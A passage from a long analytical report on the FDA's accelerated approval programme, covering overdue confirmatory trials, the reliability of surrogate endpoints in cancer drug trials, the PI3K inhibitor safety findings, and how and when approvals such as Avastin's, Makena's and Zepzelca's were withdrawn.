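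The longest delays have become shorter since then. For *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, a May 2026 conference abstract, Dardouri and DiStefano searched the FDA's public database for confirmatory requirements whose final reports had been due before the end of 2025. They found 24 that were overdue, 20 of them for cancer drugs. The median delay was about 4.6 months and the longest was 59 months. Seven were more than a year late.

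These 24 are not comparable with the 19 off-schedule trials in the FDA's 2024 figures, so the two counts don't show that delays had grown. The FDA counts a trial as delayed once it misses any milestone, including its start date, whereas Dardouri and DiStefano counted only missed final reports. They also used the public database, and the FDA warns against comparing that database's numbers with its annual report.

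They mainly wanted to estimate how many people each delay concerns. For every drug, they began with the number of Americans who have the disease and narrowed it to those who would qualify for the treatment. The smallest group, for the cell therapy afamitresgene autoleucel, was about 334 people with advanced synovial sarcoma, a rare soft-tissue cancer. The largest, for adagrasib, was roughly 33,700 to 36,500 people with a genetic form of lung cancer. These figures count eligible patients, and the number who took the drugs may be much lower. Still, a delay of a few months on a drug with 35,000 eligible patients could leave more people uncertain than a delay of several years on one with 334.

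Delays also extend well beyond accelerated approval. In *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, Hilzenrath (2026) analyzed FDA records for KFF Health News and found that many drug and device studies ordered after approval were behind schedule or overdue. The required safety study for Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, had enrolled 21 of a planned 300 patients about four years after the drug's approval.

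### A study that found 86 percent complete

A July 2026 study in JAMA Network Open seemed to contradict most of this. Maximilian Siebert of the Harvard-MIT Center for Regulatory Science and colleagues found that companies had completed 76 of 88 postmarketing trials, or 86 percent, by the end of 2023. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, reported the result under a headline to the effect that most sponsors complete their trials.

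The difference probably comes from the sample. Siebert and colleagues started with 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 and counted 59 with at least one postmarketing requirement or commitment, for a total of 88 safety or efficacy trials. That is very few compared with the more than 1,800 postmarketing requirements the FDA set in fiscal years 2018 to 2023 alone. But many of those requirements were for older drugs, or called for laboratory work or analysis of existing records, so they would not all belong in a count of trials for new drugs.

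But that doesn't explain the whole gap. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) covers 220 new drugs approved from 2015 to 2019, of which 62 had paediatric requirements, covering 137 studies. A larger group of drugs from overlapping years seems unlikely to contain fewer with requirements of any kind, unless the 88 trials are a selection from a much longer list.

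The dates suggest that the selected trials were largely short or already well advanced at approval. The researchers counted 86 percent of them as completed by the end of 2023, though some of the 370 drugs reached the market only that year. Yet by September 2024 companies had fulfilled only 8 percent of the requirements that the FDA set in fiscal 2023, and 16 percent of those from fiscal 2022. FDA review adds some time between finishing a trial and fulfilling a requirement, but hardly enough to explain such a difference. The 86 percent figure therefore should not be applied to the requirements as a whole.

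Studies that are completed can still report late. Siebert and colleagues noted long delays before companies published results, particularly for paediatric trials. An earlier study of postmarketing commitments, which RAPS also covered, found that nearly all the completed or terminated trials had reported results, but about 82 percent of the results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov had missed their deadline. For 12 of the 27 commitments that companies had to report on, the FDA's public databases showed neither a closure nor an up-to-date status.

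In the 2026 study, companies had published 94 percent of the completed efficacy trials but only 75 percent of the safety trials, according to Al-Faruque. Doctors are therefore less likely to see the studies meant to find harm. But finished studies are often useful. A systematic review, *New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US*, found that over half of the studies produced new information for medical practice or led to regulatory action, such as a changed label, even though many were late or incomplete.

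### Why studies stall

Recruitment is the most familiar obstacle. Patients who can already get the drug from a doctor have little reason to risk a placebo. The FDA cites difficulty enrolling patients for "a marketed drug" as an example of an unforeseen delay, though this difficulty is now predictable. Officials gave the GAO the same explanation in a separate audit of medical devices.

The problem should be worst for rare diseases. If only about 334 people in the country qualify for a treatment, every patient who gets it outside the trial makes the trial noticeably harder to fill.

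Medical Economics reported that the inspector general's audit also named changes in the standard of care and in a drug's ownership as common challenges. If a better treatment appears halfway through a trial, the comparison group is receiving care that doctors would no longer choose, so the result will be of little use to them in deciding between current treatments. The company may have to redesign the trial and recruit again. A change of owner causes delay because the buyer takes on a trial it did not plan and may have more urgent uses for the staff.

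These delays don't require bad faith, but companies also have a financial reason not to hurry, because they can sell the drug before the trial is finished. The HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue confirmatory trials. Some of the drugs may work, so the money was not necessarily all wasted, but the estimate shows how much revenue companies can collect before they know whether their drugs work.

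A company that is confident in its drug gains from finishing the trial, because a good result leads to regular approval and removes the threat of withdrawal. If the company has doubts, the trial costs money and may end sales. Companies therefore have the most reason to delay trials of the drugs least likely to work. In the previous section's formula, f is the chance that the company finishes the study of a bad product. If companies with weak drugs are slower, f will be lower than the average completion rate, and using even an accurate average for f would make the follow-up look more protective than it is.

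How far companies act on this incentive is uncertain. The breast cancer indications in the BMJ Medicine study fit the pattern: those that did not extend survival took more than twice as long to resolve as those that did. But there were only six of them, and a disappointing result can take longer to interpret than a clear success. The study that HCPLive covered could not identify the reasons for the delays it counted, though it concluded that manufacturers "face few consequences" for them.

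The enforcement record supports that conclusion. In the early 2000s, companies had volunteered for most of their postmarketing studies, and the FDA had no authority to make them finish. It could withdraw an accelerated approval if the company left its study unfinished, but Pharmacy Times found no record that the agency had ever done so. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to require safety studies. A company that falls behind on a required study now breaks the law unless it can show good cause, and the FDA can fine it. The FDA's fiscal 2024 report mentions the agency's enforcement powers but gives no count of fines.

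Paediatric studies provide the clearest evidence of what happens when the FDA does complain. Of the 137 studies that McGonigle and Bourgeois followed, 65 fell behind at some point. The FDA can send a formal letter of noncompliance only after a company misses the deadline for the final report. It sent letters about 9 of the 65 studies. Companies then completed two of the nine, and the other seven were still late a median of 4.1 years after the letter. The law forbids the FDA to fine companies over paediatric studies, and a bill introduced in 2023 to change that did not pass.

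Weak enforcement cannot be the only cause. In the same group, 84 percent of studies of digestive and metabolic drugs fell behind, compared with 33 percent of studies of nervous system drugs, although the law treated them alike. Probably some diseases are harder to study in children, or companies have less to gain in some markets.

The main threat against companies with accelerated approvals has always been withdrawal of the drug, which is much more severe than a fine but also much harder to use. When a trial is late, nobody yet knows whether the drug works. Withdrawal would punish the company for the delay, but it would also take the drug away from patients who believe, perhaps correctly in some cases, that it is helping them.

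## Whether the studies could answer the question

A company can finish its confirmatory trial on time and still leave doctors unsure whether the drug helps. If the FDA approved a cancer drug early because it shrank tumours, a second trial showing that it shrinks tumours adds little. The cancer researcher Bishal Gyawali made this objection in a report by Michigan Public (2019), asking how a surrogate measure that the FDA had treated as too weak for full approval at the start could later confirm a benefit.

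### What a confirmatory trial has to do

Many cancer drugs receive accelerated approval based on a single-arm trial, in which every patient gets the drug. These trials usually report the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Researchers can measure this without a comparison group because advanced tumours seldom shrink on their own. If 40 patients in 100 respond, the drug probably caused nearly all of those responses.

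Deaths are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many patients would have died without the drug. If 30 of the same 100 patients die within a year, the drug might have saved ten others or killed ten of the 30, and the trial would look the same either way. Researchers can compare the patients with earlier ones, but people who join trials are often fitter than other patients, and care improves over the years. A very unusual side effect may still stand out in a single-arm trial, but a modest rise in deaths from infection probably won't if the patients' cancer already makes infections common.

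A comparison group solves this problem only if its members resemble the patients on the drug. If doctors choose who gets the drug, they may pick the patients strong enough to tolerate it, and those patients would have lived longer anyway. Random assignment prevents this, and in a large enough trial it also balances differences that nobody measured.

The trial also has to measure something patients care about. In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (2026), patients consistently put overall survival and quality of life first. The haematologist Edward Cliff argued in *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, an American Association for Cancer Research article, that the best measure depends on the cancer. He would emphasise survival for a highly lethal cancer such as glioblastoma. Patients with slower cancers may go on to several other treatments that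 also affect how long they live, so for those cancers he wants good data on quality of life alongside the other results.

Finally, the trial needs enough patients, or more exactly enough deaths. Let h be the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate in the comparison group. With two groups of equal size, a standard approximation puts the number of deaths needed at

31.4 / (ln h)²

for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A drug that halves the death rate needs about 65 deaths. One that cuts it by a quarter needs about 380, and one that raises it by a quarter needs about 630. Tumours usually start growing again well before patients die, so a trial can be large enough to measure tumour growth and far too small to rule out extra deaths.

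### What happened to 46 cancer approvals

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examines how often confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better. It covers the 46 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, so each company had more than five years to test whether patients benefited. The table follows the breakdown in a RAPS report by Hayes (2024).

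| Position by mid-2023 | Indications | Share of the 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Converted, with longer survival and better quality of life | 7 | 15% |
| Converted, with longer survival only | 7 | 15% |
| Converted, with better quality of life only | 6 | 13% |
| Converted, with neither | 9 | 20% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Unresolved after a median of 6.3 years | 7 | 15% |

The FDA converted 29 of the 46 approvals (63 percent). Only 20 of the 46 (43 percent) had evidence that patients lived longer or better, and the FDA converted the other nine on other grounds.

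The measure was usually progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. The FDA often accepts a delay in progression as evidence of benefit, but Liu and colleagues counted only survival and quality of life. In a second analysis, they looked at all 48 conversions to regular approval among the cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023, including approvals less than five years old. According to AACR, progression-free survival supported 44 percent of the conversions and overall survival 40 percent. Another 14 percent were based on response rates, usually combined with how long the responses lasted. The FDA also converted one approval after a negative confirmatory trial.

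None of the 28 conversions from 2013 to 2020 relied on response rates, compared with seven of 19 from 2021 to 2023. In 2022, for example, the FDA converted the approval of the lung cancer drug capmatinib after the company added patients to the original single-arm trial and followed them for longer. The new data gave a firmer estimate of how often tumours shrank and for how long, but there was still no comparison group. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* (2026) lists similar FDA requirements for cancer gene therapies approved on response rates, including more mature response data and longer follow-up.

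Longer follow-up has some value, because tumour shrinkage that lasts two years is more likely to matter to the patient than shrinkage that lasts two months. But the capmatinib data could not have shown that patients were dying sooner than they would have on another treatment.

Even a well-designed trial may study different patients from those the drug was first approved for. In 62 percent of the 48 conversions, the regular approval covered a different use from the accelerated one, most often an earlier stage of treatment for the same cancer. Testing the drug earlier in treatment makes recruitment easier, because those patients cannot yet get it as an approved treatment. A successful trial gives more people a useful drug, but if the trial fails, doctors still don't know whether the drug helps the sicker patients for whom the FDA first approved it, and a company can argue that the failure isn't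 evidence about them.

Liu and colleagues also found that the FDA and companies were withdrawing failed indications faster. Time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for indications approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Part of this drop comes from the method, because nobody could have observed a ten-year delay by 2023 for a drug approved in 2017. Time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years over the same period. The cut-off date cannot explain that rise, because it makes such times look shorter.

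### Trials that measured the surrogate again

*Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (Skydel, Egilman and colleagues, 2022) examined the design of the confirmatory trials for 38 drugs, 28 of them for cancer, that first reached the market through accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017. The FDA had required 52 such trials. For 23 of the drugs, or 61 percent, every trial had a surrogate as its main endpoint. Another 13 had at least one trial whose main endpoint was a clinical outcome such as survival. The researchers found no trial registration for the remaining two.

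For the drugs in the 61 percent figure, the companies had planned the trials around a surrogate and probably enrolled too few patients to settle the question of survival. Some survival data may still exist for those drugs, because a trial that mainly measures a surrogate can also record deaths.

By the end of 2020 the FDA had converted 15 of the 23 drugs with only surrogate endpoints, compared with 6 of the 13 with a clinical one. With so few drugs, the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, it may be because surrogate results arrive sooner, so more of those trials had finished. Drugs may also pass surrogate tests more easily because they had already passed one.

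Medicare and Medicaid spent $67.9 billion on 37 of the drugs through 2020, three-quarters of it after conversion. Drugs with only surrogate endpoints accounted for $40.3 billion. Median annual spending on a converted drug rose from $35 million before conversion to $199 million afterwards. The data do not separate spending by use, and many of the drugs gained new uses over the same years, so conversion was not the only cause of the increase. Still, most of the spending came after the FDA had accepted the confirming evidence, when the company had less reason to produce better evidence.

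In the earlier model of early release, s is the chance that the study detects a bad product, so a weak study has a small s. A small s does not by itself favour waiting, because a company that waited for the same weak study would also release most bad products. Early release should instead be compared with waiting for a better study. Suppose a good trial before approval would catch nine bad drugs in ten, while the surrogate trial that follows early approval catches only four in ten. The other numbers are the same as in the worked example, with every study finished on time and every bad result acted on. A bad drug then stays on sale for an average of 10.2 years after early release, compared with 1.2 years if the company had waited for the good trial. Early release goes from a gain of 1.2 to a loss of 0.6, even though the company and the regulator did everything they had promised.

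### The case for surrogate measures

BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* attacked the paper by Liu and colleagues for giving the false impression that about half of these cancer drugs are useless. The criticism concerned their finding that 41 percent did not improve survival or quality of life, a figure that combines the ten withdrawn indications with the nine converted on other evidence.

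BioCentury is right that a benefit nobody has demonstrated may still exist. If all seven unresolved indications show a benefit, the share with a demonstrated benefit rises from 43 to 59 percent. If the nine converted on other evidence also help patients live longer or better, it reaches 78 percent. According to Oncology Nursing News (2024), Liu and colleagues noted that larger trials or longer follow-up might give different results. They also warned that relying on published survival and quality-of-life data could have led them to overestimate the benefit. Their study therefore measures how often companies had proved a benefit after five years, which is less than how often the drugs worked but is what the companies had agreed to find out.

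The best argument against demanding survival data is that patients switch treatments. When a patient in the comparison group gets worse, it is often unethical to refuse them the new drug. Suppose the drug adds six months of life whether patients take it first or later. If everyone in the comparison group eventually switches to it, both groups gain six months and the trial shows no difference in survival. If half switch, the average difference is three months. Researchers could then dismiss a useful drug. Progression-free survival would avoid this problem because researchers measure it before patients switch.

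But switching hides harm just as well as benefit. If the drug shortens life by six months whenever patients take it, a trial in which everyone switches will again show no difference. Switching therefore makes a finding of no difference in survival harder to interpret, but doesn't make it reassuring. It also explains little about quality-of-life results, because researchers can compare quality of life while the two groups are still on different treatments.

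With rare diseases, there can be too few patients for a large enough trial. By the formula above, a trial would need about 380 deaths to reliably detect a 25% drop in the death rate, but only about 334 Americans are eligible for the sarcoma therapy afamitresgene autoleucel. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking beyond randomised trials in such cases. It compared patients with solid tumours in ordinary care and found better outcomes with most of the accelerated-approval drugs than with existing treatments.

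Three of the four researchers work at Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. The larger problem is that doctors chose which patients got the new drugs, rather than assigning them at random. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences such as age, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient was too frail. Records of this kind, like a small trial, could reveal a very large benefit but are poor at distinguishing a small benefit from a small harm. For the rarest cancers, researchers may never learn whether a drug helps, in which case a promised confirmatory trial offers little protection and the FDA should demand more evidence before approval.

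Some surrogates are reliable. The FDA accepts lower blood pressure and, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues note, lower LDL cholesterol as grounds for regular approval. For HIV drugs, it accepts lasting suppression of the virus in the blood.

To validate a surrogate, researchers gather many randomised trials and check whether the drugs that improved the surrogate most also improved survival most. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a 2026 paper on prostate cancer, describes the thresholds that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care sets for the correlation between the two effects. The institute calls a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the correlation's 95 percent confidence interval is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper end is no more than 0.70. At a correlation of 0.70, differences in the effect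 on the surrogate account for only about half of the variation in survival effects from trial to trial.

The prostate cancer paper argues that researchers should validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug and each stage of treatment, because a measure that tracks survival well for one class can fail for another that shrinks tumours equally well but causes more fatal infections. Cliff accepts that surrogates work well in some cancers, according to MDedge. But Skydel and colleagues, citing earlier reviews, report that most surrogates in cancer trials, including response rate and progression-free survival, do not correlate strongly with overall survival. The defence of surrogates is sound where researchers have done this validation, but it does not justify using a measure for conversion merely because the FDA accepted it for early approval.

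### The PI3K inhibitors

The PI3K inhibitors used to treat blood cancers show what randomised trials can reveal after results from single-arm trials have looked promising. These drugs block an enzyme that helps cancerous B cells, a type of white blood cell, survive and multiply. From 2014 to 2021 the FDA approved four of them: idelalisib, copanlisib, duvelisib and umbralisib. Each received accelerated approval for at least one slow-growing lymphoma, based on response rates in single-arm trials.

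The first warning came in 2016, when Gilead, the maker of idelalisib, stopped several randomised trials that added the drug to other treatments for patients at an earlier stage of their disease. It stopped them because more patients were dying in the idelalisib groups, mostly from infections. These excess deaths would have been hard to detect in a single-arm trial, since people with lymphoma often get serious infections anyway.

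Duvelisib's main randomised trial compared the drug with an older antibody, ofatumumab, in 319 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia or a closely related lymphoma. The median time before progression or death was 13.3 months on duvelisib and 9.9 months on ofatumumab, and the FDA gave duvelisib regular approval for these diseases in 2018. After five years of follow-up, median survival was 52.3 months on duvelisib and 63.3 months on ofatumumab.

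The trial could not establish that duvelisib shortened lives. The estimated death rate was 9 percent higher on duvelisib, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 21 percent lower to 51 percent higher. By the formula above, a trial needs about 630 deaths to reliably detect a 25 percent increase in the death rate, which is almost twice the number of patients in this trial.

In April 2022 the FDA presented its cancer advisers with the evidence on PI3K inhibitors as a class. In five of six randomised trials, all but copanlisib's, the estimated death rate was higher among patients taking the PI3K inhibitor. Most of the individual results could have been due to chance, but together they were hard to dismiss, especially because the drugs were known to cause severe infections and inflammation. The advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future approvals of PI3K inhibitors should be supported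 by randomised data.

By the time of the vote, companies had already announced that they would give up the accelerated approvals of duvelisib, idelalisib and umbralisib. Bayer did the same for copanlisib in 2023, after its confirmatory trial failed. Gilead said it had struggled to enrol patients in idelalisib's confirmatory trial. Follow-up therefore worked partly by luck, because much of the evidence against the class came from trials that companies had run to win approval for other uses of the drugs, not from the studies that the accelerated approvals required.

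Something similar happened with a drug for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer. The FDA approved melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto) based on its response rate in a single-arm trial. GeneOnline reports that the later randomised trial met its main goal of longer progression-free survival, but also suggested that the drug reduced overall survival. If the researchers had looked only at the main goal, the trial would have counted as a confirmation. A drug can delay the growth of a cancer and still shorten life if its side effects kill some patients or leave others too weak for their next treatment.

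A negative answer can also be useful to a drug's maker. The myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin lost its accelerated approval after a trial in which the drug alone did no better than existing treatment, according to AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology*. The company later showed in a randomised trial that a combination containing the drug beat standard treatment, and the FDA approved that combination in late 2025.

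The PI3K cases helped change the FDA's advice to companies, but not the law. No statute requires a randomised trial before accelerated approval of a cancer drug, or survival data before conversion. The agency now says in its guidance on cancer drugs that it prefers randomised trials to single-arm ones, and explains when it may still accept a single-arm trial. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that the guidance also explains how a company can use one randomised trial for both stages. The company can seek accelerated approval on an early result such as response rate, then continue the trial until it has the evidence for conversion. This gives the FDA a comparison group from the start, and most of the trial's patients have enrolled before the drug goes on sale.

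The FDA next turned to survival data, holding a workshop with AACR and the American Statistical Association in July 2023. In draft guidance in August 2025, it recommended that companies running randomised cancer trials plan in advance to check survival for signs of harm, even when another outcome is the main endpoint. Guidance does not bind companies, but they have good reason to follow it because the same agency decides on their applications. This is institutional learning at the deepest of the three levels described earlier, but the draft came nine years after the idelalisib deaths.

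### Surrogates without a follow-up duty

Accelerated approval at least obliges the company to run another study. Many cancer drugs reach patients on surrogate endpoints without that obligation. A 2026 study in JAMA, covered in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, examined 385 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025, excluding blood cancers. Just over a quarter were accelerated. Most were regular approvals on surrogate endpoints, typically to add a use to a drug already on sale. The researchers worried that the FDA was using accelerated approval too little, because regular approval removes the requirement for a confirmatory trial.

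The FDA's list for 2025 shows the same divide. Of 17 new cancer drugs, eight received accelerated approval and nine regular approval. Of 38 new uses for existing drugs, 37 received regular approval. Some of those regular approvals rested on survival data. A drug that has been used for years carries less uncertainty than a new one, but experience with it in one cancer does not show that it prolongs life in another.

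A company with regular approval has no general duty to confirm that its surrogate result led to longer or better lives, though it may volunteer a study or owe paediatric or safety studies. According to RAPS, Liu says that after a drug converts to regular approval, the FDA likewise can no longer ask for trials, and companies have little incentive to run them because the result might be negative. This is slightly overstated, because the 2007 law lets the FDA order a safety trial of a drug already on the market. But the FDA first needs some indication of a serious risk, and single-arm trials alone may never provide one.

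## Whether approvals were withdrawn when the drug failed

The last step in follow-up is acting on a bad result. The FDA was slow to start doing this with cancer drugs. The earliest withdrawal in *Withdrawn*, its public list of cancer indications that have lost accelerated approval, dates from November 2011, nineteen years after the programme began.

### The count for cancer drugs

Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of cancer approvals from 1999 to 2021 and 25 since then. The increase starts a little earlier in the FDA's list, where six withdrawals took effect between 2011 and 2013, none in the next six years, and the other 25 between February 2020 and November 2024.

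At least five more withdrawals followed in 2026, bringing the total to at least 36. In April the FDA removed a lymphoma indication from Xpovio's label, the first cancer withdrawal since 2024, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). Tazverik lost both of its accelerated approvals when its maker pulled the drug. The FDA told doctors that the maker did so because patients taking it were developing new blood cancers. Krazati and Zepzelca each lost an indication in September.

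Withdrawals also came sooner after approval. By the FDA's dates, the first six indications withdrawn had been on the market for a median of 8.9 years, and the next 25 for a median of 3.6 years. Recent approvals exaggerate the drop, as they do in Liu and colleagues' figures, but the later group also includes Istodax and Marqibo, each of which had kept an indication for about ten years.

The FDA had been able to withdraw these approvals all along. The first change was that it began asking companies to give them up. Mezher (2021), in *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals*, reported that four large drugmakers had dropped cancer indications since late December 2020, while the FDA's cancer office reviewed approvals whose confirmatory trials had fallen short. Within two years companies had given up twenty approvals, most of them because of that review, according to Pink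 Sheet's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals*. By the time Congress gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure at the end of 2022, 16 of the 25 indications had already been withdrawn.

Most withdrawals are voluntary only in a loose sense, because a company that doesn't agree to withdraw can only ask for a public hearing that it will probably lose. When Gilead's drug Trodelvy failed to lengthen survival in bladder cancer, for example, the company withdrew the indication after discussions with the FDA.

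Zepzelca (lurbinectedin) shows that an approval can now be withdrawn within months of a failed trial. The FDA approved it in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes the confirmatory trial, which randomly assigned 724 people to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose of Zepzelca with another drug, or standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on chemotherapy. The combination did no better than chemotherapy, at 10.9 months. Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced the results on 12 June 2026, six years after the approval, and said in August that it would ask the FDA to remove the indication. The FDA removed it on 30 September, less than four months after the results were announced.

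The Krazati decision was less obvious. The FDA approved the drug with cetuximab for a genetic form of colorectal cancer in June 2024, after tumours shrank in 34 percent of patients in a single-arm trial. In the later randomised trial, according to OncLive's *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab in Previously Treated, KRAS G12C–Mutated* (2026), tumours shrank in 47 percent of patients on the combination and 16 percent on chemotherapy, but median survival was 21.6 and 21.7 months respectively. The estimated death rate was 17 percent lower with Krazati, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 33 percent lower to 3 percent higher, so a useful benefit remains possible. The trial had also enrolled patients at an earlier stage of treatment than the approved use, which would have given the company grounds to object. The FDA still removed the indication, 26 months after granting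 it.

### What a withdrawal rate can show

Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* covers accelerated approvals granted from 1992 to 2025 across all diseases, excluding vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies. Companies had confirmed the benefit for 60 percent of these approvals, 26 percent were awaiting results, and 14 percent had been withdrawn. Companies had requested 92 percent of the withdrawals themselves.

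In the earlier model, the share of products that are released and then removed is p × q, where p is the chance that a product is bad and q is the chance that a bad one is removed. The 14 percent withdrawal rate therefore reflects both and should not be read as a failure rate. If every withdrawn drug was bad, then with the best follow-up in the worked example, where q is 0.9, about 16 percent of the drugs were bad and fewer than 2 percent are bad and still on sale. With the weakest follow-up, where q is 0.315, about 44 percent were bad and 30 percent are bad and still on sale. The 44 percent would have to include some drugs whose benefit the FDA had accepted as confirmed, which is possible when the confirming evidence was another surrogate.

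A low withdrawal rate could therefore mean that the regulator chose well at the start or that it failed to act. A rising rate could come from worse approvals or from the regulator withdrawing old ones. Not every withdrawal follows a bad result. Of the 14 percentage points in Ronnebaum's withdrawal rate, 8 were for lack of benefit, 3 were cases where the company had run no trial, and 2 were for safety.

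A more informative approach is to start with the trials that failed and find out what happened next. Omae, Onishi and colleagues (2022), in *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, did this for 57 non-cancer indications approved from 1992 to 2018. Eight had at least one failed confirmatory trial, and by January 2022 the FDA had withdrawn one of them for that reason. That indication, for the antibiotic combination dalfopristin/quinupristin, had remained approved for 136 months.

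One in eight looks like a regulator ignoring its own evidence. The individual cases look better.

| Drug | Approved for | Confirmatory trials | Position in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalfopristin/quinupristin | Resistant bacterial infection | Failed | Withdrawn |
| Amprenavir | HIV | One of two succeeded | Converted |
| Interferon β-1b | Multiple sclerosis | One of two succeeded | Converted |
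| Zalcitabine | HIV | One of three succeeded | Converted |
| Rifapentine | Tuberculosis | Not superior to existing treatment | Converted as equivalent |
| Mafenide | Infection in burn grafts | Failed | Unconverted |
| Midodrine | Low blood pressure on standing | Stopped after enrolling 67 people | Unconverted |
| Hydroxyprogesterone (Makena) | Risk of premature birth | Failed | Unconverted |

Amprenavir, interferon and zalcitabine each failed at least one trial but succeeded in another. If each trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, a drug that works will fail at least one of two trials 36 percent of the time. Withdrawing every drug with a failed trial would therefore remove many useful ones. Zalcitabine has the weakest evidence of the three, with two failed trials, but its successful trial enrolled 2,495 people, more than the two failed trials combined.

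The case for rifapentine was different because its trial compared it with an effective existing treatment. A drug that does as well as a good one can be worth having, for instance if patients take it less often, so the FDA's decision to accept equivalence was defensible. But the decision was not especially safe, because many participants had broken the trial's protocol, and patients who don't follow their assigned treatment tend to make two drugs look more alike than they are.

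Midodrine's trial stopped too early to show much either way, so the problem was more unfinished study than ignored evidence. Mafenide and Makena were the clearest cases for withdrawal, and both eventually lost their approval. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* lists mafenide among the approvals that the FDA ended with the company's consent. On a later count, three of the eight drugs have lost their approval and four had a reasonable case for keeping it. The delays are harder to defend. Withdrawal took more than eleven years for dalfopristin/quinupristin and twelve for Makena, well past the seven and a half years at which early release became a net loss in the earlier worked example.

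Withdrawals have become more frequent outside cancer too. *Withdrawn*, FDA's corresponding list for neurological, blood and other disorders, has seven drugs, five of which lost an indication between April 2023 and January 2026.

### The three contested withdrawals

The FDA's drug centre had granted 333 accelerated approvals by June 2025 (FDA, *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint*, 2025). Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that companies have contested a proposed withdrawal only three times.

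| Drug and use | Approved | FDA proposed withdrawal | Withdrawn | Length of contest | Total time approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, breast cancer | February 2008 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months | 3.7 years |
| Makena, premature birth | February 2011 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months | 12.2 years |
| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | February 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months | 3.0 years |

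Genentech was already selling Avastin (bevacizumab) for other cancers when it applied for approval to sell it for breast cancer that had spread. In the main trial, adding Avastin to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel delayed the cancer's growth by a median of 5.5 months but did not significantly lengthen survival. The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007, but the agency granted accelerated approval two months later, on condition that two trials already under way confirm the effect.

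Genentech submitted the results in November 2009. Both trials found a statistically significant delay, but it was much shorter, at 0.9 months in one trial and 1.2 or 2.9 months in the other, depending on the chemotherapy. Neither trial found longer survival. In July 2010, the advisers voted 12 to 1 for removing the indication.

Pazdur (2010), the FDA's head of cancer drugs, made the agency's case in a memo, *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*. He suggested that the first trial might have overstated the benefit by chance, because researchers stopped it early, after 65 percent of the planned events. He weighed a delay of a month or two in the cancer's progression against severe bleeding, perforations, strokes and heart attacks. Between 0.8 and 1.2 percent of the patients in the breast cancer trials had died because of Avastin.

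Many patients and families wrote to the FDA to say that Avastin was helping them. Pazdur answered, fairly, that patients took Avastin with chemotherapy, so nobody could tell from one person's experience which drug had worked. He accepted that some patients might benefit but saw no evidence that such a group existed and no way to identify its members in advance.

Roche refused to give up the indication, Perrone (2010) reported for the Associated Press in *FDA*. The FDA could not remove it immediately because the company had a right to request a hearing, as the agency's *Questions and Answers about Avastin* explained. The hearing notice in the Federal Register (2011) shows that the dispute was narrow. Both sides accepted the label's account of Avastin's dangers, but they disagreed about whether a smaller delay still confirmed a benefit and whether that benefit justified the risk. Genentech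 also wanted to keep the approval while it ran a new trial. It had suggested that Avastin might work especially well with paclitaxel, which the confirmatory trials had not tested in the same way, but Pazdur found no evidence for this. According to the notice, the law says the FDA "may" withdraw an approval after a failed trial, so the agency would have a choice even if the failure were clear.

At the June 2011 hearing, the advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, according to R&D World. That November, FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval, concluding that Genentech had not shown the drug to be safe and effective for breast cancer, as The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision* reported. She withdrew it rather than narrow the label because the company had failed to identify patients whose benefit outweighed the risk, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast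 Cancer Claim*. Genentech did not appeal.

Withdrawing the Avastin approval took two years from the arrival of the results. The FDA deliberated for thirteen months before proposing withdrawal, which was longer than the company's appeal took. The process did answer the right question and lead to a decision, and people whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed often cited Avastin as a case where the programme worked as intended.

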